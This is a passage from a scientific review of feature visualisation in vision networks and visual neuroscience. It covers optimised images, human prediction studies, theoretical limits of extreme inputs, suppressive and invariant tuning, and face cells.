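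The experiment had no condition with natural exemplars, so it shows that MACO improved on the older method but not whether it works as well as such photographs.

Görgün and colleagues included units in middle layers when they tested VITAL. Besides the ratings for named categories, participants judged how well an optimised image matched photographs that strongly activated the same unit. VITAL did best on this task and on a simpler multiple-choice test. But VITAL is designed to imitate reference photographs, so a close visual match is partly a result of its design. In a stricter test, people would see either VITAL's images or its reference photographs, then predict how strongly new photographs activate the unit, including some that activate it only moderately.

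### Newer vision models and learned features

Recent experiments have tested features found by sparse autoencoders instead of channels, and have used tasks other than sorting photographs. Colin and colleagues tested between 500 and 1,300 such features in each of six vision transformers. For every feature, participants saw one MACO image, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs activated it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

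In the clicking task, a click scores 50 if it lands on a spot with average heatmap strength and 100 if it lands on the strongest spot. For example, if the average lies at the 70th percentile of the heatmap, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from there to the top and scores 75. The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs. Among four models of similar size with broader training, it was about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. People can therefore use these explanations to find features in newer models, and they can't inflate their scores by elimination because there is no second photograph to rule out.

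These scores don't show how much the optimised images helped, because everyone saw the images together with exemplars and heatmaps. Repeating the experiment with each kind of reference on its own would show how much each one helps. The scores also measure how well people can tell where a feature is active within a photograph, so someone could score well without being able to tell which of two photographs activates it more.

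Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence and the lowest clicking score. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask people only whether a feature seems interpretable, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did with 16 students. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead asked crowd workers which of two sets of exemplars was more coherent. Their choices matched an automated score in 79% of cases overall. Agreement was 56% when the two sets had nearly equal scores and 94% when the scores were far apart. This is good evidence that the score measures how alike the exemplars look, but the task doesn't test whether anyone can predict a feature's response.

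It is also unclear how much sparse autoencoders help people predict responses. In an exploratory analysis, the automated score that Zimmermann's group introduced in 2024 did not differ systematically between a layer's original units and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Because the score depends on visual similarity, it could fail to detect an improvement that people would notice in a harder task.

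*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a task closer to predicting a feature's full range of responses. Its 21 participants studied five strongly activating photographs for each feature, then rated its activation as low, medium or high in 16 parts of ten more photographs. Five of these were strongly activating and five were random, so participants also had to recognise when a feature was inactive. The study covered two features, leafless branches and water, and participants took 25 minutes on average to complete both. At that rate, judging each of the 7,680 features in one of Colin's larger autoencoders once would take about 1,600 hours.

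## When an optimised image misdescribes a unit

The prediction experiments measured what people learn from an optimised image, not how the network processes it. A photograph and an optimised image might both activate a unit strongly, but for different reasons. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check for this and proved limits on what can be inferred from the inputs that activate a unit most and least.

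### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an optimised image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet's output units, because each unit's category is known. They picked ten categories at random and made ten optimised images for each, using the 2017 method from Olah's group. They then recorded the activations in every layer for these images and for photographs that the network classified correctly.

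To compare two images in one layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, which is high if the same units are relatively active for both images. Even unrelated photographs have something in common, so they put the result on a scale with two reference points:

s = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same category, r_diff is the average between photographs of different categories, and r_opt is the average between optimised images and photographs of the category they are meant to show. If these are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32 in some layer, then s = 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the optimised image resembles photographs of its category as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 would mean that it resembles them no more than photographs of other categories do.

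The scores were close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, where a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with a photograph of a pizza as with the optimised image for "cat". The scores rose in the last third. Some agreement is expected there, because an image can hardly activate the cat unit strongly without activating many of the units that feed into it.

Geirhos and colleagues accepted that an optimised image could have unusual colours or textures, and so differ from photographs in the early layers, without being misleading. They were more concerned about differences in the middle layers, which Olah's group had described as responding to parts of objects.

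The group used two other collections of photographs to test whether any unfamiliar picture would score badly. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside those categories. In both collections, photographs of the same category resembled one another more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity can't account for the low scores, but the group acknowledges that optimised images may be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

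The paper's conclusion that these images do not explain how networks process natural images is a little stronger than the experiment supports. A low score means that the overall pattern of activations is different, but some visible features may still be relevant. For example, an image tiled with dogs' eyes could score badly even if the "dog" unit does depend on eyes. The experiment also covered only the output units of one network and one way of making the images. Units in the middle of a network, which researchers most need help understanding, have no agreed category from which to choose comparison photographs.

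An image must pass the check to be trustworthy, but passing is not enough. Geirhos and colleagues describe a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to grass, an optimised image of a realistic cow on grass could still pass, because the network would process it much as it processes the photographs. A viewer might then call the unit a cow detector. Natural exemplars carry the same risk, and they pass automatically because they are photographs. A good score for VITAL's images would partly reflect how Görgün and colleagues make them.

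### Different functions with the same extremes

Suppose an optimised image passes the check and really is the best possible input. It is still only one point on the unit's tuning function. Take two units whose inputs a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1:

f₁(a, b) = 0.9a + 0.1b and f₂(a, b) = 0.1a + 0.9b.

Two units can both have their lowest activation, 0, at input (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1). A researcher who knows only these inputs and activations has the same information about both units. But if the first unit gives 0.9 at (1, 0) and the second gives 0.1, any prediction based on that information will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

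The best input contains a and b at full strength, although each unit depends almost entirely on one of them. If each input is limited only separately, a linear unit's highest and lowest responses, and the inputs that produce them, reveal the sign of every weight and the total size of the weights, but not how that total is divided among the inputs. Ponce's group had this problem with their ideal images for first-layer units.

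Capping the norm at 1 instead solves the problem for linear units, because the best input is then about (0.99, 0.11) for f₁ and (0.11, 0.99) for f₂. It doesn't solve it for nonlinear units such as the complex cell, which can have the same optimised image as a simple cell.

The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues covers many more kinds of function. They considered units whose inputs and activations lie between 0 and 1. The user receives the most and least activating inputs and their activations, and can apply any rule to predict the activation for every other input. A rule that always predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that for most of the kinds of function they studied, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

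The proof uses pairs of functions that share the same extremes. Suppose a unit has a single input x, with its minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1 at x = 0.8. Another climbs from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the information given, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so the user can't even tell which extreme the activation is closer to.

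Knowing what kind of function the unit computes helps in only a few cases:

| What the user knows about the function | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network, trained or not | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| It consists of linear pieces, or it only ever rises or only ever falls | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | The error can still be a quarter of the range or more |
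| It changes no faster than a known rate | Useful only if that rate is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No general guarantee |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Exact prediction |

The limit on the rate of change is easiest to see with one input. Suppose a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If its slope cannot exceed 1, it must be a straight line between those points. If the slope can reach 1.2, the value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the slope can reach 2, that value can be anything from 0 to 1.

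Geirhos and colleagues slightly understate the problem for linear functions. Their appendix claims that a linear function of two inputs can always be recovered if its minimum is at (0, 0), but f₁ and f₂ are a counterexample.

### How much the theorem says about trained networks

The theorem guarantees that every function has a misleading partner with the same extremes, but not that training would ever produce one. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a small network to compute. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units like them, because answering that would require knowing which functions training tends to favour.

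The theorem also uses a strict standard of accuracy. A rule fails if it is badly wrong about a single input, even one that looks like television static and nobody would show the network. Someone who needs the rule to be accurate only on photographs might do much better.

People did better than chance with optimised images in the first Tübingen experiments. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a person's way of reading the images may work for some functions and fail for others with the same extremes. Someone looking at the images can't know in advance which kind of function a unit computes.

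That reply is correct, but the misleading functions matter in practice only if networks contain them. The Tübingen results are some evidence that people's interpretations fit many of GoogLeNet's channels, at least for photographs at the two ends of the activation range. In two other networks, people shown optimised images performed close to chance on less extreme photographs. The theorem shows that an optimised image is not guaranteed to describe a unit correctly, so researchers have to measure how useful these images are for each kind of network and input.

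Natural exemplars are not guaranteed to describe a unit correctly either. Two simple functions can share their five or ten strongest inputs and still differ elsewhere, even close to those inputs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore expect their theorems to extend to exemplars, so the theorems give no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

On this account, units that behave more like linear functions should be easier to understand. The group tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann's group had measured human accuracy. Starting from 20 strongly activating photographs per unit, they ran gradient ascent and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. For a linear unit, it would not change at all. People tended to be more accurate on units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy.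 But a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had a correlation of only 0.02. The group calls the evidence preliminary, and it is weak support for training networks to be more linear.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the researcher. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its optimised images while barely affecting its behaviour on natural images. They therefore advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on these images when checking a model that someone else trained. For other purposes, they recommend using optimised images to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm it.

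### Supernormal stimuli

Biologists who study animal behaviour had a similar problem with supernormal stimuli long before anyone synthesised images for neurons. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that provokes a stronger response than the natural object it replaces. The best-known example comes from herring gulls, whose chicks peck at a red patch on the parent's lower bill to make it regurgitate food. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes a test in which two chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red patch and 26 times at one whose patch had been painted yellow.

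Two years later, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip than at a model of the parent's head. They did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison in a closely related species. Her chicks pecked at the rod an average of 20.9 times in 30 seconds, compared with 10.4 times for an ordinary model head.

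She also made versions of the head, each with just one of the rod's features. White stripes raised the rate to 17.1 and a red colour to 13.9, but a longer bill (11.1) and a thinner one (10.5) made almost no difference. Someone who saw only the rod would probably have thought its length and thinness important. The input (1, 1) is misleading in the same way, because it shows b at full strength even for the unit that hardly uses it. The four separate increases add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5. This is roughly how a linear unit would behave, and the best stimulus for such a unit combines all the helpful features, whether or not they occur together in nature.

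However, the effect was not reliable. In a second experiment, Ross-Smith removed one feature of the rod at a time. The ordinary head attracted 20.1 pecks and the complete rod 22.0, which was not a significant difference. The rod without stripes attracted only 14.1.

Tinbergen warned in 1948 that a maximal response to a model does not prove that the model is optimal, since a highly motivated animal may respond fully to anything with the minimum of suitable features. Some of Ross-Smith's chicks may have been close to their maximal response. The same problem can arise with a neuron if several different images drive it to its highest firing rate.

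A strong response can also occur for the wrong reason. Ross-Smith describes a 1981 study by Conover and Miller in which gull chicks called at head-like models but were relatively silent in front of rods that they pecked vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. If they had counted only pecks, the rod would have seemed to be an exaggerated parent. They noticed the difference because they also measured calls, much as Geirhos and colleagues also looked at units they had not optimised for. Pecking is the behaviour of a whole animal, so the comparison with a single neuron is only an analogy.

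### What a recording from the real neuron can correct

Optimised images can have a supernormal effect on single neurons too. Victor notes that synthesised images have driven V4 neurons beyond the range of activity seen with natural images. These responses are real but hard to interpret. If a neuron never fires above 50 spikes per second in ordinary life, the cells that receive its signals have had no chance to adapt to a rate of 70. Victor also speculates that such images might produce patterns of activity across many neurons that differ in kind from the patterns for natural scenes. Experimenters could test this by recording from a whole population and comparing the patterns, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the layers of GoogLeNet.

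The gap between the activations produced by optimised images and by photographs varies across artificial networks. Geirhos and colleagues found a large gap in an ordinary ResNet-50 and a smaller one in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The best photograph activated some units in the second network slightly more than the optimised image did.

A digital twin adds another possible error, because the search finds the best image for the twin and not for the neuron. Suppose a neuron's response is 3A and a second feature, B, does not affect it. If none of the photographs used to fit the twin contains B, a twin that computes 3A + 4B will fit the recordings just as well as one that computes 3A. With the norm capped at 1, the search on the 3A + 4B twin ends at A = 0.6, B = 0.8, for a predicted response of 5. The neuron's actual response to that image would be 1.8, less than the 3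 it would give to A alone, because the twin's error added B to the image at the expense of A.

Experimenters can detect this error by showing the image to the animal and comparing the measured response with the predicted one, here 1.8 against 5. They can then discard the image or add the new recording to the twin's training data. Victor considers synthesised images particularly incisive tests of models for this reason. He reports that they have exposed substantial discrepancies between real V4 neurons and the models meant to predict them.

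The same recording can't correct the other two problems. A supernormal stimulus does activate the neuron more than natural objects do, so showing it again will only confirm the strong response. Repeating a stimulus also won't make a firing rate outside the natural range easier to interpret. In an artificial network, the search usually runs on the unit itself, which avoids errors from an inaccurate twin, but an optimised image can still be supernormal or push the unit outside its usual range.

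Even for a twin's errors, the check catches only overestimates, because the search produces the images that the twin overestimates and the experimenters then show them to the animal. If the twin underestimates the neuron's response to an image that would drive it strongly, the search will pass over that image and the experimenters will never test it. To find such images, they need a method that doesn't depend on the twin, such as showing the animal a wide range of photographs or running an evolutionary search on the neuron itself.

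## What the peak response leaves out

When a recording shows that an image drives a neuron harder than anything else tested, the experimenters know the top value of the neuron's tuning function. They don't know how fast the response falls as the image changes, which images push firing below its resting rate, or which changes leave the response unchanged. Researchers have measured each of these separately.

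### Telling similar stimuli apart

Physiologists often describe a neuron tuned to orientation with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve,

r(s) = r_max exp(−(s − s₀)²/2σ²),

where r is the firing rate, s is the orientation of the bar, s₀ is the preferred orientation and σ sets the curve's width. The curve is flat at its peak, so turning the bar slightly hardly changes the response there. Take a neuron with a peak of 50 spikes per second and σ = 20°, and count its spikes for one second. If the bar turns from the preferred orientation to 5° away, the average count falls from 50 to 48.5. With Poisson noise, counts of this size vary by about 7 from one presentation to the next, which hides the change. If the bar turns from 28° to 33° away, the average falls from 18.8 to 12.8, and these counts vary by only about 4.

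Fisher information measures how precisely a response can reveal a small change in the stimulus. For Poisson counts it is the squared slope of the average count divided by the variance. Over a counting time T the slope is T r′(s), and the variance equals the average count, T r(s). Since r′(s) = −r(s)(s − s₀)/σ²,

I(s) = T r′(s)²/r(s) = T r(s)(s − s₀)²/σ⁴.

This is zero at the peak and largest at √2σ from it, which is about 28° here. The rate there is 50/e, or 18.4 spikes per second, so I = 18.4 × 800/160,000 ≈ 0.092 per squared degree. The best possible unbiased estimate of the orientation has a standard error of 1/√I, or about 3.3°, if the responses of other neurons show which side of the peak the bar is on. The curve is steepest at 20°, but I is only 0.076 there. The maximum is further out because Poisson counts vary less when they are lower.

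By this measure, the neuron is least informative at its preferred orientation. But Fisher information compares each stimulus only with its close neighbours, and an animal may need to know which of many orientations it is looking at. *How Do Neurons Look at the World?* contrasts Fisher information with mutual information, the average amount that neural activity reveals about a stimulus. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) used a version of mutual information that gives a separate value for each stimulus.

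Butts and Goldman began with the information in a single response. If eight orientations are equally likely, an observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A spike count that narrows these to two equally likely orientations leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it provides 2 bits of information. They then averaged this quantity over all the responses that a given stimulus produces. For a model neuron with σ = 30° and little noise, the best-encoded stimuli were 37° from the peak. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the peak itself. With that much noise, a moderate count can come from a weak stimulus that happened to produce extra spikes or from a strong one that produced too few, while a very high count nearly always comes from a stimulus near the peak.

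In published measurements from V1, the average neuron fired 39 spikes at its peak and was noisy enough that it encoded its preferred stimulus best. A neuron that fired three times as much best encoded stimuli on the flanks of its tuning curve, though it encoded its preferred stimulus almost as well. Barlow's view that a high firing rate means high certainty is therefore reasonable for many cells, but whether it holds depends on how noisy the cell is.

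The most informative part of the tuning curve also depends on the task. The flanks were best at every noise level when the model neuron had to distinguish two orientations 6° apart, but the peak was best when the two stimuli were 180° apart. Changing r_max or T in the formula above only rescales the Fisher information I, so its maximum never moves to the peak. The number of neurons matters too, because pooling averages out noise. In Butts and Goldman's model of four wind-detecting neurons in the cricket, one neuron considered alone encoded its peak best at three times the measured noise, but its contribution to the group of four was greatest at the peak only when the noise reached five times the measured level.

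All these calculations assume a single bell-shaped tuning curve. Some neurons have ramp-like tuning with no peak in the tested range, and others change their tuning during the response.

### Images that lower a neuron's firing

Suppose a neuron fires at 20 + 10A − 10B spikes per second, where A and B are the strengths of two features and neither can be negative. If the image's norm is capped at 1, the neuron fires most for an image with A = 1 and B = 0, at 30 spikes per second. A second neuron that fires at 20 + 10A has the same optimal image and peak response. An image with A = 0 and B = 1 distinguishes them, because the first neuron fires at 10 and the second at 20. The optimised image can't show this difference because the search removes features that suppress the neuron.

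In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) searched for such suppressive features in 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons, with two macaques for each area. They fitted digital twins to the recordings and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose average responses the twins predicted with a correlation above 0.4.

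A neuron with a resting firing rate near zero can barely fire less, so the group concentrated on neurons with graded responses. They measured the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses to photographs. Skewness is high if a few images produce strong responses and the rest produce almost none, and it tended to be lower in neurons with a higher resting rate. The group set the limit at 2, the skewness of an exponential distribution, and found 315 neurons below it in V1 and 168 in V4. Skewness varied continuously, so the limit doesn't separate two natural types of cell.

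They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and picked those with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron. They also synthesised a "least exciting input" by using the usual search to minimise the predicted response. For V4 they used MACO's fixed spectrum. Every image had the same norm within the receptive field, so that faintness alone couldn't explain a low response.

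The least activating photographs had as much in common with one another as the most activating ones. For V4 neurons, they shared particular contours, colours or textures. The group checked this with DreamSim, the model of human similarity judgements that Zimmermann's group used. The ten least activating images were significantly more alike than random images for 281 of the 315 V1 neurons and for all 168 V4 neurons. For simulated simple cells, the least activating images were the preferred pattern with its phase shifted, and for simulated complex cells they had nothing in common. Changes in orientation, stripe width and texture, as well as phase, could suppress real V1 neurons.

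Two checks support the images selected with the twins. First, of the test photographs the monkeys were shown (75 for V1, and the same 75 in colour and in greyscale for V4), the one with the lowest predicted response usually drove these neurons below their resting rate. Second, the group scored the extreme images with other models, using the same architecture retrained from a different starting point for V1 and a different architecture for V4. The images still ranked near the top and bottom of 200,000 reference images. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one model, but models fitted to the same recordings can share errors that come from the data.

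The group described each of about 200,000 images by its similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images, then fitted a linear model to the predicted responses. In V4, this model explained 23% of the variance for the graded neurons and 13% for the others, compared with 4% and 2% when random images replaced the two extremes. For the graded neurons, replacing either extreme made the predictions worse, so the least activating image adds information that the most activating image lacks. Even with both images, about three quarters of the variance for these neurons remains unexplained.

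Karantzas and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,074 neurons from three visual areas in eight mice. In both species, images that most excited one neuron often suppressed another.

The main limitation is that the animals never saw the extreme images from the large search. In the public reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer questioned the V4 results because about half the neurons from that area were lost, and pointed out that tuned suppression was already known. The researchers replied that they had restricted their claims to well-predicted neurons and credited the earlier work. They also conceded that equal norms don't guarantee equal effective contrast for a nonlinear cell, so contrast may still contribute to the suppression.

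Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, ran the missing experiment in V4. For each neuron, they used models to choose ten preferred and ten "anti-preferred" photographs from a set of 500,000, then showed them to the monkey in a later session. For the median neuron, the typical response to preferred images was at the 98.5th percentile of its responses to random photographs, and the typical response to anti-preferred images was at the 5.5th. The anti-preferred images also produced less firing than the blank grey screen that followed them, so specific images suppress the neurons themselves and not only the model responses.

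Researchers also cannot infer what suppresses a neuron from what it prefers. Gondur and colleagues compared models of 219 V4 neurons and found that neurons with similar preferred images rarely had similar anti-preferred images. When they trained new networks to imitate these models from fewer than 5,000 images, a mix of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than random images, but preferred images alone worked worse than random ones.

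People also benefited from seeing both extremes. In a forced-choice test like the Tübingen group's, but with model V4 neurons and feedback after each trial, participants did best after seeing both kinds of reference image. Those who had seen only preferred images did about as well as those who had seen none. The test covered only ten model neurons, but it suggests that preferred images alone can do little to help people predict how a V4 neuron will respond.

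### Changes that leave the response alone

Each run of gradient ascent finds only one of a complex cell's many equally good images. Repeating the search from other starting images finds more of them for the idealised energy model. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, showed that this can fail for a slightly imperfect complex cell. Their model cell responded at more than 80% of its maximum for every phase but had a single best phase, and four of six searches ended at that image. Agreement between repeated searches therefore doesn't show that a unit is selective for everything in the picture.

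Their solution was to optimise six images together and reward differences between them. The search maximises

Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term adds up the activations. In the second, P is the probability of an image under the image prior, a generative model of photographs. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images, measured by the activations they produce in the preceding layer.

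The average distance between images would be a poor substitute for the minimum. Suppose six images lie on the complex cell's circle of best inputs, three at one phase and three at the opposite phase. Their average squared distance is 2.4, the same as if they were evenly spaced around the circle. The smallest distance is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so only the minimum favours even spacing.

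A larger λ gives more varied images but weaker activations. In artificial networks, the group used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum, a threshold they chose by looking at the images. They tested a layer of 256 units in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. Within that limit, the smallest distance between images could grow at least twofold for every unit, and a hundredfold for some. Units in an untrained copy with random weights allowed much less variation, so most of the variation that the trained units allowed came from training.

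One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position and orientation of the lines. Another responded only when there was a circular shape in the lower half of its field, but the shape's colour and size could vary. A single optimised image for each unit would have shown a grid at one angle or a circle of one colour, and a viewer couldn't have known which details mattered. ResNet-50 had far fewer units like the grid unit, even though it was trained on the same photographs and classified them about as accurately.

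Cadena and colleagues also warn against optimising an image for a whole channel, as Olah's group usually did. The image has to activate the same filter at every position, so the method itself makes the result tolerant to shifts. For one unit that needed a circular pattern in a particular corner, the equivalent procedure produced a field of edges with no circle.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* applied this approach to living neurons. Using the loop that Walker's group developed, the researchers synthesised 20 "varied exciting inputs" for each mouse V1 neuron. These images differed from one another as much as possible, but each had to have a predicted response at least 85% as strong as that to the best image. In recordings from 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images evoked an average of 75% of the response to the best image, below the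 85% minimum set in the model.

Strong responses to varied images would mean little if the images were all nearly the same, so the group made control images that were closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than any of the varied ones. Random alterations of the best image evoked 55% as much activity as the varied images, and natural photographs similar to it evoked 63%. The neurons therefore tolerated certain changes but were sensitive to other, smaller ones. From the activity of the whole recorded population, a simple classifier could tell two of a neuron's varied images apart with a median accuracy of 80% (chance is 50%), so poor eyesight doesn't explain the tolerance.

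The varied images revealed a kind of receptive field that a single best image had not. In many neurons, one part of the field needed a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. The researchers called this bipartite invariance and tested it with new images. Those with the fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of texture in the other evoked 86% as much activity as the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that filled the whole field with texture. The group had chosen these neurons because their images varied, but randomly selected V1 neurons gave similar results.

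The texture part also tended to respond best to finer patterns than the other part did. In the digital twins, nearly all the neurons responded more strongly to an image with a boundary between two gratings than to one with a single grating. These cells may therefore help separate objects from their backgrounds, though the experiment didn't test whether the mouse uses them for this.

Finding the same thing by collecting natural images would have been slow. The researchers searched 41 million patches of photographs, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the best predicted response. For 63% of neurons, they found no more than 20 such patches, and these were less varied than the synthetic images.

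The method defines invariance as a response that stays strong when the stimulus changes. This definition suits V1, but the researchers note that it may not suit inferotemporal cortex, where a neuron's response to an object often changes with the object's size or position while the ranking of objects by response strength stays the same.

### Weak and negative activations in networks

In many artificial networks, a unit's output can't show suppression because the network replaces negative totals with zero. Totals of −5 and −0.1, for example, both reach the next layer as zero. Gondur and colleagues found that this makes the responses of network units more one-sided than those of neurons. The median skewness was 0.87 for their V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50, and 4.43 for units in a late layer.

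Knowing what fails to activate a one-sided unit is still useful. When the group trained small networks to predict ResNet-50 units, adding the least activating images to the most activating ones improved the predictions substantially. They explain that if a unit detects dogs, a model trained only on dogs may learn small differences between breeds and never learn that cats and aeroplanes leave the unit inactive. People, however, predicted these units equally well with and without the least activating images, perhaps because those images had no recognisable feature in common.

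Leaving out the middle of a unit's activation range can be more misleading than leaving out the bottom. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit that responded most strongly to snow-related images and more weakly to dog-related ones. Descriptions based on the top images missed the dogs. The study revealed them by dividing the range from zero to the maximum into eight equal steps and plotting each category's share of each step. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that a unit's description changes with the range of activations considered. Its preliminary experiments indicated that networks use several of these ranges in their decisions.

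Images further down the ranking can differ in content from the top ones even when the unit has only one role. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels units automatically, found that its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to them. Labels for simple properties such as colour fitted these lower-ranked images better. Part of the reason is that the image collection contained few examples of each complex concept. If 100 of 50,000 photographs show snow, the top 5% contains 2,500 images, and at least 96% of them must lack snow even if the unit is a perfect snow detector. Researchers need to compare activations as well as ranks, since a perfect detector would have almost no response to the images without snow.

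Weak activations can also make up most of a unit's output. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for one image in 1,000 and 2 for one image in ten. The strong activations contribute 0.01 per image on average and the weak ones 0.2, 20 times as much. A display of the top nine images would show only images that activate the unit strongly.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes attaching concepts to intervals of a unit's activation instead of to the whole unit. Each interval is centred on the unit's average activation for examples of the concept, and the researcher chooses how many standard deviations it extends on each side. If a unit averages 2 for dogs and 6 for snow, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, intervals extending two standard deviations on each side run from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 7. The method separates concepts less well when their intervals overlap.

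For V4 neurons, *Letting the neural code speak* uses the photographs at both ends of the response range. A display for a network unit can also cover the middle, with a few example images from each interval of activation and a count of the images in that interval. This shows what the unit responds to at each level and how often that level occurs.

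## Face cells: a test of naming a neuron after its best stimulus

Physiologists call a neuron a face cell if it responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. In macaques, many of these cells cluster in *face patches*, small areas of the inferotemporal cortex that lie in similar places in different animals. The name suggests that the cell responds to an image because the image shows a face, but the cell might respond to visual features that most faces share with some other things. Physiologists already knew that face cells respond somewhat to clocks, round fruit and single eyes. These responses were weaker than the responses to faces, so they didn't show which explanation was right.

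### Evolved images that people do not see as faces

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for a clearer counterexample, an image that activates a face cell as strongly as a face does but doesn't look like one. They produced candidates with the evolutionary search that Ponce and colleagues had used. They measured each neuron's preference for faces with the index

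(r_face − r_other)/(r_face + r_other),

where each r is an average firing rate above background. They counted a neuron as a face cell if its index was above 0.5, which means that faces evoked more than three times the response that other objects did. The main analysis covered 39 images evolved for face cells in four monkeys and 47 evolved for neurons that responded more to other objects.

The evolved images drove face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One cell fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images. Crowd workers then judged the images in six experiments, two of which asked about faces directly:

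| Images | Average "faceness" rating, from 1 to 5 | Share of answers reporting a face |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 4.9 | 94% |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 3.1 | 84% |
| Evolved for face cells | 1.6 | 19% |
| Evolved for other neurons | 1.4 | 11% |
| Photographs of other objects | 1.2 | 5% |

When people had to describe each image evolved for a face cell in one word, the most common answer was "monkey" (14%), and only 4% of answers were "face". The redrawn faces show that the generator could produce a recognisable face, so its painterly style explains only part of the low ratings.

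The name "face cell" better described the cells' responses to natural images. Face cells tended to fire more for images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. But in photographs, the features that drive these cells usually occur together with a face, so an experimenter can't tell which of the two matters. The evolved images separated the features from faces, and the cells responded to the features.

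This result shows that a face cell can respond strongly without a face. But evolved images don't occur in a monkey's surroundings, so a high firing rate there could still reliably indicate a face. Bardon and colleagues accept that these cells may well serve to detect faces, and note that only experiments that alter the cells' activity could test this. They also point out that the neurons were in monkeys, but people judged the images. A monkey might see a face where a person doesn't, which is a reasonable worry because people often answered "monkey".

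Face cells also respond to photographs of objects that happen to look like faces, mostly without needing the whole arrangement that people need to see a face. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from eight macaques and found that face-selective sites responded more to these illusory faces than to matched objects. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face explained only about 0 to 2% of the variation in a site's responses to the illusory faces. Most of the sites' preference came from the parts that stood for eyes. When the experimenters showed those parts in isolation, the summed responses preserved 75 to 78% of the preference, but people's ratings preserved only about 16% of the original difference between illusory faces and matched objects.

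### What responses to other objects reveal

If face cells respond to general visual features, their weaker responses to other objects should be informative too. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. They recorded responses at 449 sites in the inferotemporal cortex to 1,379 images, 447 of faces and 932 of other objects. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* later reanalysed these recordings.

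The group described each image by the activations it produced in a network trained to classify objects. They then fitted a model of each site's responses using only the non-face objects. This model could predict how strongly a site preferred faces. The responses to objects also provided information about a site's tuning that responses to faces alone did not.

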